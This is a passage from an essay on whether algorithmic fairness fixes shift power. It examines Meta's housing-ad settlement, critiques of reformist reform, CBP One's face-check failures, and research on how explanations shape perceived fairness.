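- Marginalisation, or exclusion from social and economic life. Claimants can suffer this even while an office watches them closely, because they must put up with intrusive treatment to get help.
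- Cultural imperialism, when a dominant group's outlook becomes the norm and everybody else counts as deviant. A fraud model can do this by building in the assumption that poor people are more likely to cheat.
- Violence that society tolerates against certain groups. Naudts points to airport scanners that misread transgender travellers' bodies and expose them to invasive searches.

A fix can reduce oppression without reducing domination. If Rotterdam's investigators had stopped going through people's laundry, claimants would have suffered less humiliation, but the city could have resumed the searches whenever it liked. The reverse is also possible, since a claimants' assembly with full control of the office could vote to treat migrants worse than anyone else. Power over decisions has much more to do with domination than with oppression, so a test of power will miss some serious wrongs.

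Naudts also warns against using these words for every disadvantage. For Young, oppression happens to social groups, but a model may disadvantage people who share only a pattern in their data. They may have a real grievance without being an oppressed group. Domination covers their case more easily, because it requires only that someone can interfere with them at will. Naudts's example is an online service that is free to rewrite its algorithm without asking its users, even if it never does.

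### Three questions for any fix

The list of choices and the idea of domination suggest three questions to ask about a fairness fix:

1. Which choice leaves the operator's hands?
2. Who receives it?
3. Is the fix revocable?

The answer to the first question should name something the managers could do before and can't do now. For example, "The office can no longer stop a payment before it has proof" is specific enough, but "The office is more accountable" is too vague.

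For the second, it helps to distinguish kinds of recipient. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between state power, which comes from making and enforcing rules; economic power, which comes from resources; and social power, which comes from people's capacity to act together voluntarily. If the managers let the vendor set the cut-off, they give that choice to a company, which has economic power. A court that takes over the cut-off has state power, and a claimants' union with a veto over it has social power. Only the union's veto directly builds the power of the people the office decides about, though a court can still help them indirectly, particularly if they can bring cases themselves.

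A fix is *revocable* if the operator can undo it alone, without legal or political consequences. Revocability matters to domination because an operator that can take back a concession at will has kept the power and is choosing not to use it. Breaking a promise made at a press conference is harder than dropping an internal target, but easier than defying a court. It is not always good for a fix to be hard to undo. A ten-year contract for a "fairer" model would bind the managers, but for the vendor's benefit.

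### The same rule, by choice and by court order

Suppose the welfare office adopts a rule that the rate of wrongful flags must not differ between women and men by more than two percentage points. The managers might adopt it on their own after a week of bad press, or a court might order it. Either way, the software and the letters sent the next morning would be the same.

When the managers adopt the rule themselves, they keep every choice they had, and they can drop the rule once newspapers stop covering the issue. The court order moves the choice of how unequally to spread mistakes from the managers to the court, and the managers can't take it back alone. This transfer of power is real but narrow, because the managers still decide how many people to investigate and whether to stop their payments. Claimants gain a say only if they can go to court when the office breaks the rule.

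Meta, the owner of Facebook, has come close to running both versions at once. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in how it chose which users saw housing ads. Meta agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which keeps the audience that sees an ad close to the audience that could have seen it. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which it did voluntarily. The comparison is a good one, except that the rule concerns who sees an ad rather than error rates, and the court approved a settlement instead of imposing an order after a trial.

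Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out how the rule works. For sex, the measure is

variance = ½ · (|e₁ − d₁| + |e₂ − d₂|)

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for men and women. An impression is one showing of an ad to a user. Among the users the advertiser's targeting allows, e is each group's share of impressions from all advertisers over the previous 30 days, and d is its share of this ad's impressions. If men and women each have an e of 0.5, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to bring the variance to zero. The settlement required a variance of at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and for estimated race in 81% of them.

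For housing ads, the settlement limited how much the audience that saw an ad could differ from the audience eligible to see it. Meta also had to notify the government before adding new targeting options, and the court would settle any dispute about them. The settlement did not reduce Meta's power over job and credit ads.

The choices Meta lost went to the government. The Justice Department could reject the new system and go back to suing. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked compliance every four months, but Meta proposed and paid it, with the department's consent. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied and had no privileged access to the company's internal data. The main terms, as the department summarised them, gave Facebook's users no role.

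Meta also kept a good deal of control over housing ads. An ad with a thousand impressions counted as much towards the target as one with a million, so Meta could meet the target mostly with small ads. It could also meet the target by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people outside that group. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that because the rule counts impressions, not people, showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

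The two versions differ most clearly in what Meta could undo. Meta could not drop the rule for housing ads on its own while the settlement lasted. The settlement did not stop it from dropping the voluntary rule for job and credit ads, but perhaps Meta was not entirely free to do so, because skewed delivery of those ads may also break discrimination law.

The court's supervision was temporary, however. When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Unless something has replaced the settlement since then, Meta can now change the housing rule without answering to the court. Meta is still bound by the Fair Housing Act, but the government had to sue to enforce that law before.

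## The argument that fairness fixes leave power intact, premise by premise

Under the settlement over housing ads, Meta gave up a few choices for a few years and kept the others. Several writers on technology think most fairness fixes achieve less than that. Some think the fixes do harm, because a system is harder to get rid of once it looks fair. Together, their claims make an argument for opposing such fixes, or at least leaving them until last. Few of these writers would accept every step, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

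### How the distinction reached algorithms

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) presented Gorz's distinction to data scientists who wanted to use their skills for social good. In Green's version, reformist reformers start within an existing system, while non-reformist reformers start from the social conditions they want. Green thinks nearly everything data scientists propose is reformist, because they tend to judge a model by how accurately and efficiently it serves an institution's existing aims.

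Green explains the danger with an idea from computing, the greedy algorithm, which always takes the next step that improves things most. A walker in fog who follows this rule will reach the top of some hill, but it may be a small one, and every step from there leads down. Similarly, a welfare office could keep improving its fraud model until it was the best possible, when it might have done far more good by looking for people missing out on benefits.

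Even so, Green accepts that reformist reforms can be valuable under the right conditions, though they may also entrench the status quo. Green mainly wants data scientists to compare their proposals with other possible reforms, including ones that involve no software, and not only with how things are now.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) turned this into a method. "Formal" algorithmic fairness means judging a decision in isolation, by whether people who are alike at that moment get the same treatment. A university meets this test if it applies one standard to every applicant's grades, even if Black applicants went to worse schools. "Substantive" algorithmic fairness also covers what happens before and after the decision, so reformers should reduce the inequalities that feed into it and the harm to people who come out of it badly. Without changing the model, the welfare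 office could rewrite the question that single mothers keep misreading and go on paying people while it investigates them.

Balch calls the usual approach *algorithmic reformism* and uses Polack's definition of it, in which critics get an algorithm redesigned "without changing the underlying problems and design requirements it is supposed to satisfy". Balch imagines researchers who write software to share out food at a food bank. Their first version feeds as many people as possible by giving nearly everyone a tiny portion and the last person in the queue whatever remains. A reformist repair would even out the portions, explain them, and let people dispute their share. Balch thinks this is better but not enough, and that the researchers should also involve the people who use the food bank and ask whether another way of distributing food would do more to reduce undernutrition. They might find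 that the real problem is how donors divide food among food banks, which no change to this software would solve.

James and colleagues make a similar complaint about digital access. New York replaced its payphones with free wi-fi kiosks, promoted as a way to connect poorer neighbourhoods. Critics say the real aim was to collect and sell data, including data from the phones of people who connected. The kiosks gave residents internet access but also exposed them to data collection by companies, which those who could least afford another connection were least able to avoid.

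Their example of refusal is a campaign in Toronto against Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned to fill a dockside district with sensors. About 30 residents started the campaign, which grew to more than 1,000 people. They worried about privacy and transparency, but they also objected to a private company shaping part of their city, and complete openness about its data would not have met that objection. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020. It blamed business conditions in the pandemic, so it is hard to know how much the campaign influenced the decision.

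Ruha Benjamin raises a related doubt about accuracy. She asked what it means to be "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations", in reply to Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who has campaigned for technology that works for everyone. If police used face recognition to track protesters, software that recognised Black faces as reliably as white ones could leave Black protesters worse off.

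Two writers on criminal justice apply this thinking to prediction software. Barabas (2019), in *Beyond Bias*, argues that people who try to make the software more accurate by removing narrow kinds of bias miss the main issue, which is whether the software reinforces punitive practices. Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, argues that governments and companies have the money and expertise to build their own preferences into the software, while the people it scores generally don't. Ugwudike still accepts that technical remedies are useful, as long as they address these wider causes of bias.

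### The argument

A strong version of the argument that runs through this work goes as follows:

1. The main wrong in automated decision systems lies in who holds power over whom.
2. Most fairness fixes leave that power where it was.
3. Such fixes entrench the system, which makes it harder to shrink or remove.
4. We can tell in advance which fixes will do this.

Therefore, campaigners should oppose fixes that fail to shift power, or rank them last.

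Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, because a fix can achieve nothing without doing any damage. Green mentions a small experiment in which showing software engineers their profession's code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour. If that result is typical, such codes are useless. They are harmful only if they get in the way of something better, such as regulation, and Green says companies do point to them when they want to avoid it.

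Balch mostly criticizes fixes for falling short. Balch thinks rights of appeal and audits could deepen people's power, but only once governments pass rules strong enough to back them up. That is a reason to ask for more, but an argument for *opposing* a fix also needs premise 3.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on the fix, so a general verdict would not be very useful. Balch's "algorithmic reformism" covers everything from statistical adjustments to human oversight, and some of these fixes do shift power. The people at the food bank, for example, gain a little when they can dispute their portions.

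### Is power the main wrong?

The best support for premise 1 is the perfectly accurate model that counts as fair while it stops 1,000 single mothers' payments, because bias cannot be all that is wrong there. *Fixing to Die*, Jack Bandy's Real Life essay about big technology companies, makes the related point that critics who list a company's scandals one by one imply that its ordinary business is acceptable. Similarly, if a newspaper reports only the welfare office's mistakes, its readers might conclude that the office's other investigations are acceptable.

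But "main" is too strong. Suppose claimants take over the welfare office and run it through an elected assembly. The assembly buys scoring software that wrongly flags women twice as often as men. The software flags a woman who filled in her form correctly, and she loses her rent money. She can complain that the office treated her as a suspect for no good reason, and that being a woman put her at higher risk of this. Both complaints would be just as valid if the old managers were still in charge.

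A defender of premise 1 could reply that error and discrimination are only symptoms, since people who controlled the office would not put up with them. That may often be true, but a claimants' assembly could also treat a minority badly. The risk of such harms is also part of what makes it bad to live under someone else's power. If the managers had never wrongly stopped a payment, republican philosophers would still object to their freedom to do so, but most claimants would probably care much less about it.

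Green's later work doesn't fully support premise 1 either. It treats social hierarchy as the core of inequality, but it also counts a reduction in harm as progress. If the office kept paying people under investigation, Green could welcome the change immediately, while someone applying a test of power would first ask whether the managers could go back to stopping payments next month.

It is much easier to defend the weaker premise that unaccountable power is one of several serious wrongs and that fairness fixes often do nothing about it. But this premise supports only a weaker conclusion, because a fix that leaves power intact may still correct another serious wrong, so it is not automatically the lowest priority.

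### Do small fixes entrench the system?

Critics have several mechanisms in mind. People may stop objecting to a system they think has become fair. Officials may take credit for a modest reform and ignore demands for a bigger one. Campaigners may spend years arguing about how to carry out the fix. By then, an operator may have closed its paper-based alternative, which makes going back expensive.

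*The Reformist Trap* (Butler, 2025) makes this argument about prisons in a review of a book by the legal scholar Judith Resnik, who proposes that punishment must not "ruin" people. Butler predicts that lawyers would spend decades litigating over what counts as ruin, and that courts would approve any punishment that fell short of it. Butler's precedent is *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 ruling that gave poor defendants in the United States the right to a lawyer. In the decades that followed, the imprisonment rate quadrupled, and the racial disparity in incarceration rose from two to one at the time of the ruling to seven to one in the 2000s. In Butler's view, the right to a lawyer made the courts look fair while they became much more punitive.

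These figures show that the right did not prevent mass imprisonment, but they don't show that the right contributed to it. Many other things changed in those decades, including the war on drugs, which Green notes is often named as a primary cause. To show entrenchment, Butler would need a reason to think that fewer people would have gone to prison if poor defendants had continued to face trial without lawyers. That seems unlikely, at least for the defendants who avoided conviction because they had lawyers.

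Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can decide at random who hears about the small remedy. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. The big remedy was a tax on carbon emissions, and the small one was a "nudge" that would give households green electricity unless they opted out. Introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with the problem without paying much. When the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect went away, and people supported the nudge as much as before.

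This is evidence that a small remedy can undermine a larger one. It is a weaker argument for opposing small remedies, since it suggests that campaigners could support a fix and avoid much of the damage by being honest about how little it does. The finding also may not apply well to software. A carbon tax costs most voters money, whereas voters who don't claim benefits would hardly notice if the welfare office stopped scoring applications, unless they were worried about fraud. And the experiments measured what people said they supported, which is different from what a city council does over ten years.

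A researcher could run the same kind of experiment on algorithms by telling half of a sample of residents that the vendor had equalised its error rates, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone whether the city should keep scoring claimants. That would show whether the fix makes scoring more acceptable. It would be much harder to find out whether greater acceptance keeps the software in use. Comparing cities that adopted fixes with cities that didn't could mislead, because the cities under the most criticism are probably the most likely both to adopt a fix and to give up the software. Narayanan seems right that the claim is hard to test, at least over the years in which entrenchment would matter.

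The Dutch cases fit the claim rather badly. Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check after trying to remove its bias, and Rotterdam gave up its second model because its data might stand in for nationality or origin. In Rotterdam, at least, a fairness standard gave officials a reason to stop. In the United States, the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted pretrial risk scores as a reform, turned against them in 2020. These three cases show that an operator can work on fairness and still give up the system, but they can't refute a claim about what fixes tend to do, and the two cities faced more outside scrutiny than most.

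Campaigners don't always stop after a small victory, either. Stahly-Butts and Akbar describe a coalition that began fighting a $210 million youth jail in Seattle in 2012. Three years later, the city council passed a resolution committing itself to ending youth detention. That gesture might have satisfied people, but the coalition grew, and in 2018 it demanded a halt to construction. The jail still opened in 2019. In 2020, during mass protests against police violence, the county promised to close it.

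### Can we tell in advance?

In *Reforming Abolition*, the legal philosopher Daniel Fryer (2025) objects to sorting reforms into reformist and non-reformist at all. He is writing about prisons and police, but his objections apply to software too. One is that the distinction is too unclear to be useful. Ending cash bail might be non-reformist, because it attacks detention before trial and stops courts from jailing people for being poor. Or it might be reformist, because imprisonment after a conviction would then look more legitimate. Requiring police officers to buy their own liability insurance could discourage violence or improve the image of the police. Fryer suspects that almost any change short of getting rid of an institution could make it look more legitimate, and that almost any small change could also expose its flaws and bring more people into the movement against it.

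Most of this uncertainty is about what people will think and do after the reform. It is easier, though not always simple, to find out which decisions the reform takes away and who gets to make them instead. Suppose police departments could employ only insured officers, and insurers could refuse to cover an officer with a violent record. Some of the department's power to keep that officer would pass to an insurance company, and none to residents. For bail, someone would need to read the law to see whether judges could still jail the same people on other grounds.

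Premise 4 holds up fairly well if it means that we can often see whether a fix shifts power. But the argument needs us to foresee whether a fix will entrench the system, and the premise is weak on that reading.

Even the easier question can't be answered until the details of the reform are known. Teresa Kalisz, in Regeneration's *Rethinking Reforms*, points out that a reform often looks quite different by the time a government enacts it, because legislators weaken the radical parts and add concessions to business. Campaigners who demand a claimants' veto over the welfare office's software might get a committee that the managers have to consult once a year, and they would learn little about that committee from having evaluated the veto.

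Fryer and Green also disagree about how to judge small improvements. Green thinks we can do so only by debating what a perfect society would be like, because people with different ideals will want different next steps. Fryer draws on philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson and Amartya Sen, who argue that we can recognise something better without knowing what would be best. For example, we can prefer a Basquiat to a toddler's collage without a theory of the perfect artwork.

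Fryer seems right about this, but most of Green's advice still holds. The walker in the fog needs to know that there are other hills nearby, not which mountain is the highest in the world. A welfare office that compared its new model with not scoring anyone, or with a search for unclaimed benefits, would have a decent list of alternatives without having to decide what a perfect welfare state is. Fryer's comparison leaves out the order of events. A change can be better than what we have now and still block something much better later, and nobody would discover this by comparing the two situations.

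### People who need help now

Fryer's most troubling objection is that the distinction leads abolitionists to turn down help for people who are suffering. Mariame Kaba, a prominent American abolitionist, has called commuting death sentences to life without parole a perfect example of a reformist reform, because it makes people less likely to get out of prison. Ruth Wilson Gilmore opposed California's Proposition 47, which reclassified some felonies as misdemeanours and applied the change to people already convicted. The criticism was that it reinforced the idea that some people deserve to be in prison. Within three years, the measure had led to the resentencing and release of almost 4,700 people. Fryer finds it hard to see why anyone should leave those people in prison for the sake of a goal that many abolitionists admit they may never reach.

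The abolitionists' best reply is that their framework does not require this. Proposition 47 improved material conditions, the fifth of Stahly-Butts and Akbar's elements. It also shrank the prison population and applied to past cases, so it would do well on at least two of the other elements. The Movement for Black Lives, whose platform includes abolitionist demands, also supports some policies that it calls "less transformational" but necessary given how people live now.

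This reply works for Proposition 47 but is less convincing for death sentences. Life without parole keeps a prisoner alive but does little for the other elements, and a prisoner on death row would presumably care most about staying alive. Much the same is true, with lower stakes, of a claimant whose payment was wrongly suspended but would have continued under a better model. She has no obvious reason to accept the suspension so that other people can have a stronger campaign.

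However, attention to material conditions does not justify every fairness fix. Stahly-Butts and Akbar reject reforms that help some people at the expense of others. A vendor could equalise the rate of wrongful flags between women and men by flagging more innocent men, without flagging fewer innocent women. The system would be fairer by one measure, but claimants as a whole would be worse off.

### Reform and the strength of a movement

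Fryer also thinks that turning down modest reforms is bad tactics. Movements need numbers, and a reform that helps people can bring them together, whereas a more ambitious victory may divide them or lead them to stop organising. For the risk of demobilisation, he relies on Akbar, who cites Kalisz. This is plausible, but like the claim that small reforms entrench the system, it is a prediction about movements, and Fryer offers little more evidence for it. There are counterexamples. In 2015, for example, a coalition in San Francisco defeated a plan for a jail that would have cost more than $200 million. Stahly-Butts and Akbar report that more than eighty organisations then mobilised to shut an existing jail.

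A more useful warning in Fryer's article is about what he calls selective hearing. When the US Congress was preparing its 1994 crime law, prominent Black politicians wanted action on crime but preferred a bill that funded prevention and alternatives to prison. Supporters of the harsher law emphasized their call for action but ignored their criticism of the bill. The same could happen to campaigners against welfare software. If they told the city to scrap its fraud model and spend the savings on caseworkers, the council might scrap the model and keep the savings. Managers would lose a power, but applicants might wait longer for their money.

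Some critics on the left think the distinction overrates reforms. Horras (2018), in *Reforms are just reforms*, calls the term "non-reformist reform" nonsense. Horras argues that universal healthcare would save many lives in the United States and is worth fighting for, but that other capitalist countries have had it for decades and the struggle for it didn't lead to a revolution in any of them. Horras thinks campaigners can win concessions from a capitalist government but cannot use it to shift the balance of power. In Horras's view, these wins don't add up to the collapse of the system, and socialists who believe they do will only get confused. Horras sees any revolutionary potential in the organising people can do while they fight for reforms.

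Kalisz agrees that reforms don't add up to socialism, but complains that Horras leaves a gap between today's struggles and the long-term goal. Unlike Horras, Kalisz thinks a law can change the balance of power. The Taft-Hartley Act makes militant action by American workers difficult, so repealing it would make them stronger. Kalisz mainly disagrees with people who use Gorz's term now. Gorz assumed a mature workers' movement that had already shown its strength in mass strikes, while his present-day followers hope that reforms will help to *create* such a movement. Kalisz expects governments to grant only weak versions of the reforms these followers ask for until that movement exists.

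Neither critic gives much reason to stop applying the distinction to fairness fixes. A claimants' group that wants to stop the welfare office from suspending payments doesn't have to show that this would bring down capitalism. But Kalisz's point about strength matters here. If claimants won a veto over the software but had no organisation to use it, the managers could wait until nobody turned up to the meetings.

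### Ranking fixes or vetoing them

How much entrenchment would it take to justify opposing a fix that helps people? The better model would cut the welfare office's needless suspensions from 700 a year to 400. Campaigners want a binding rule against stopping payments during an investigation, and expect to win it in T years. If the office adopts the better model, the pressure on it eases, which delays the rule by D years.

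Without the better model, 700 × T people wrongly lose their payments before the rule arrives. With it, the number is 400 × (T + D). So the better model does more harm than good only if

400 × (T + D) > 700 × T

which simplifies to D > 0.75 × T. If the campaigners would otherwise have won in four years, the better model would have to set them back by more than three years before claimants were worse off overall.

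By the same reasoning, if the fix reduces the number only from 700 to 680, a delay of just over six weeks would cancel out the benefit. If the office merely rewrites its letters and still suspends 700 people, any delay makes things worse by this measure.

The calculation is crude: it leaves out the distress that a clearer letter might prevent, and it counts a wrongful suspension this year as no worse than one in five years' time, though the two would usually happen to different people. It also assumes that the campaigners will win. If they won't, there is no win to delay, and even the small improvement is worth having. Still, the calculation suggests that the fear of entrenchment is most reasonable when a fix does very little for anyone. Campaigners would need good evidence of a long delay to justify opposing a fix that would spare hundreds of people a year, and the research on entrenchment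 doesn't provide it.

Ranking fixes is easier to justify than rejecting them. A group with three volunteers and one free evening a week has to choose what to campaign for, and it may reasonably choose the rule against suspensions over a better model. That doesn't give it a reason to oppose a better model if the office offers one. Ranking the better model last can also be a mistake, because a large and certain reduction in wrongful suspensions may be worth more of the volunteers' time than a small chance of winning a veto.

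A veto makes more sense when the terms of the fix explicitly lock the software in. The office might sign a ten-year contract for the better model, or stop accepting paper applications when it adopts the model. We can tell that either step would make the software harder to remove without relying on a theory of social movements. Claimants could welcome the better model, publicize that it would still wrongly suspend 400 people a year, and fight the contract.

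## Changing what people see and go through

Rewriting its letters is probably the cheapest fix open to the invented welfare office, and the managers could do it without giving up any decisions. It is a user-experience fix, a kind that can change the words people read or the steps they go through, but not the decision rule or who controls it. Other examples are a shorter form, a camera step that works on an old phone, a text message about an application's progress, and an on-screen explanation of a score.

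A letter telling an applicant that she can ask for a person to review her case can be a user-experience fix or notice of a right. If managers added the offer on their own initiative, they can remove it or ignore the requests. If the law entitles her to a review and a tribunal will order one, the office has to provide it even when it would rather not. Similarly, an office that explains its scores voluntarily can choose what to leave out.

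The definition is harder to apply to the steps people go through than to the words they read. Suppose the office's website keeps rejecting an applicant's scan of her bank statement until the deadline passes. She gets no money, even though the eligibility rules don't mention scans. In practice, the office pays people who are eligible and whose scans go through. Repairing the upload page would change who gets paid without changing the written rules or the managers' control over them.

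### A camera at the border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched the phone app CBP One in October 2020 for travellers, cargo carriers and others. From January 2023, people without visas in central or northern Mexico could use it to book an appointment at one of eight border crossings. They had to enter their details, share their phone's location and take a live photograph. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CBP Home Mobile Application and "Self-Departure"* (2025), CBP inspected most of those who got an appointment, put them into removal proceedings, where they could claim asylum, and released them on two years' parole, a temporary permission to be in the country.

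The app had a large influence on who reached an officer and when, though it did not judge anyone's asylum claim. CBP maintained that people could still turn up without an appointment, while advocates called the app close to mandatory. James and colleagues point out that when governments move services online, they also tend to cut offline alternatives, so a single fault can shut people out.

Aid groups soon reported that the photograph step was rejecting Black and darker-skinned applicants. In the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications*, Guerline Jozef of the Haitian Bridge Alliance said she had spent up to an hour and a half trying and failing to get the app to recognise pictures of two families, one from Haiti and one from Venezuela. Erika Pinheiro of Al Otro Lado, which gives migrants legal help, said many darker-skinned people had been unable to upload a photograph.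 The Border Chronicle reported that a shelter in Reynosa had installed construction lights for people to shine on their faces. The lights seemed to work for adults but not for children under six, and families could not apply together if the app accepted only some members.

CBP told the BBC that the app "does not utilise facial recognition technology". This was true but did not answer the complaint, because the app ran a *liveness check*, software that judges whether the camera is pointing at a real person or a picture of one. CBP used face recognition later, at the crossing, to compare a new photograph with stored ones. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told a House panel that the agency's face matching worked for 99.5 percent of people from African countries, but that figure was for the software at the crossing. Defense Daily reports that she acknowledged problems with the liveness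 check and said that changes in procedure had fixed them. When a congressman replied that complaints were still coming in, she made the weaker claim that the changes had "significantly cut down" the errors. In January 2024, according to Biometric Update, Human Rights Watch was still warning US agencies that the check did not always work for people with darker skin.

It is hard to know how much of the trouble was due to skin tone. Pinheiro thought that weak internet connections and cheap phones contributed. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, later found that people had made far more scans than the supplier of the biometric software had expected, which increased error messages (FedScoop, *CBP could have better prepared for tech challenges with app, watchdog says*). But a brighter lamp would not fix a bad connection, so the shelter's experience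 suggests that the face check was at least part of the cause. CBP was in the best position to find out how much skin tone mattered. It asked for every applicant's nationality and had broken down its face-matching results by region, so it could presumably have done the same for failed liveness checks.

CBP responded to many other complaints, and the Congressional Research Service's *CBP One Application* (2023) lists them along with the changes. CBP made the app available in Haitian Creole as well as English and Spanish, let families apply under one profile, and improved the app for slow connections. It also made the location check more precise, because the app could reject people in Mexico who were standing close to the border. The list includes no change for the complaint about darker skin.

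CBP also offered more appointments a day, which was more than a user-experience fix because it let more people through. The other repairs could not do that while appointments were scarce. Repairing the camera made the competition fairer, but when it helped a Haitian family get an appointment, another family missed out.

### From CBP One to CBP Home

The booking function was still working on the morning of January 20, 2025, NBC New York (2025) reported. U.S. Customs and Border Protection removed it at noon, as Donald Trump took office. *CBP Removes Scheduling Functionality in CBP One App* (2025) announced that all existing appointments had been cancelled. There were tens of thousands of them.

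In March 2025 the agency renamed the app CBP Home and added a function called Intent to Depart, which people without legal status can use to tell the government they plan to leave. In May, the government began offering to pay for their travel and to give them $1,000 after confirming through the app that they had returned to their home country.

Repairing the app took no decisions away from CBP. The agency still decided whether to offer appointments, how many to offer, what people had to submit, and what happened to someone whose photograph failed. The app became easier to use, but applicants gained no say over any of those decisions. CBP could also undo the repairs, since it could remove the whole booking function in a day.

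If anything, the app gave CBP more power. The agency had previously received no information about undocumented people before they reached a crossing. With the app, these people sent CBP their names, photographs and locations in advance.

People who had already entered the country had a little more protection, because a statute governed their parole. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended it by mass email. In March 2026 federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the department had not followed the procedure the law required, and she restored the parolees' status. NPR's *Federal judge rules DHS illegally stripped immigration status from thousands* (2026) reports that nearly 900,000 people were affected. That figure may be too high, because the judge limited the class to people who had received such an email and were still in the United States.

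Three weeks later the department announced a new round of terminations, and Burroughs declined to stop it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* explains that her order had undone a faulty procedure but had not entitled anyone to parole. The statute therefore limited how the department could end parole much more than whether it could. That protection is weak, but none of the improvements to the app had limited the department at all.

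The relaunch mainly shows that the government can repurpose a system without the agreement of the people who have used it, as it did when it turned an app for entering the country into one for leaving it. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier repairs did harm. An administration that wanted to end the appointments would surely have done so however well the camera worked, and it could have built a departure app from scratch.

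A well-designed screen also doesn't seem to explain why people leave. The programme had helped about 132,000 people leave the country by July 16, 2026, according to Axios' *How Trump's "self-deportation" push has ramped up* (2026). About half of them were in immigration detention, and the programme's case managers now work in 40 detention centres. Detainees who accept the offer spend an average of 17 days locked up, compared with a typical 50. People facing that choice, with a payment that has risen to $2,600, probably care very little about how easy the app is to use.

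The designers of such software may have no more control over its purpose than its users do. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes meeting Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. When she and a colleague learned that a client asking for help with its software was involved in harming migrant families, they drafted a letter of protest. A chief officer's reply was basically "do your job". The company then hired an outside contractor, so the client got the help it wanted without Francine having to do the work herself.

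### Can an explanation make a decision feel fairer?

Suppose the welfare office kept the same model but added a paragraph to each letter explaining the score. If applicants then viewed the office more favorably, it would have gained acceptance without changing any decisions. Several experiments suggest that explanations can have this effect, though not reliably.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested how 267 people responded to three features of an imagined loan-approval system: an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's ratings of how fairly the system informed them, and a way to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Both ratings contributed to how fair people thought the system was overall. The researchers found no evidence that human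 oversight made a difference, which is a problem for operators who rely on it to reassure people.

Users may trust a system's explanations even when they contain no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a prototype that recommended food. One group of participants got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got "placebic" explanations, which were worded like reasons but said nothing informative. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But the three groups had only 30 participants in total, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them.

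The kind of explanation can matter as well. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, presented people with decisions about such things as loans, promotions and insurance, and explained them in four ways:

- how much each piece of information had counted
- what would have had to be different for the result to change
- a similar case from the past
- how people in the same categories had generally fared

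When participants could compare several explanation styles, they tended to judge decisions explained by a similar past case as less just. When they saw only one style, the situation mattered so much more that the researchers could not detect a clear effect of the explanation. A welfare applicant would normally see one style, so an office that spent a year perfecting it might gain very little.

Explanations can also make people less willing to accept a system. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed about 160 online workers explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. Some styles of explanation increased the workers' confidence that the model was fair, but others helped them notice that it treated similar people differently. Explanations should therefore not all be dismissed as public relations, but it matters who writes them, because an operator that can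 choose the style can avoid the ones that expose its mistakes.

The outcome people get from a decision may matter more than any of this. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Ruotong Wang, F. Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about an algorithm that would award a qualification giving access to more work. The workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

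The finding is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a kind letter will not easily win over someone who has just lost her rent money. But most of the welfare office's applicants don't lose anything. Suppose 80 percent of the 9,000 people it pays as usual think the process is fair, and only 10 percent of the 1,000 it investigates do. A survey of all 10,000 would find that 73 percent think it is fair. If the office doubled the length of every suspension, and all 100 satisfied people under investigation changed their minds, that figure would fall by just one percentage point.

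Explanations can also affect the decisions of officials who read them. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) asked people to judge someone's occupation from a short biography, showing them a model's recommendation and highlighting the words behind it. The highlighting did not help participants tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. They overruled recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were plainly about gender, but accepted stereotyped errors when the words seemed relevant to the job. An investigator at the welfare office might likewise trust a mistaken flag because the reasons on the screen looked sensible.

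These experiments measure what people think shortly after reading about a decision, and most of the participants had little or nothing at stake. They show that an operator can sometimes improve its ratings without changing its decisions. The evidence on entrenchment is too thin to show whether better ratings help keep a system running for years.

### Paperwork and money

The best argument for user-experience fixes is that many people who qualify for a benefit never receive it, partly because of paperwork.

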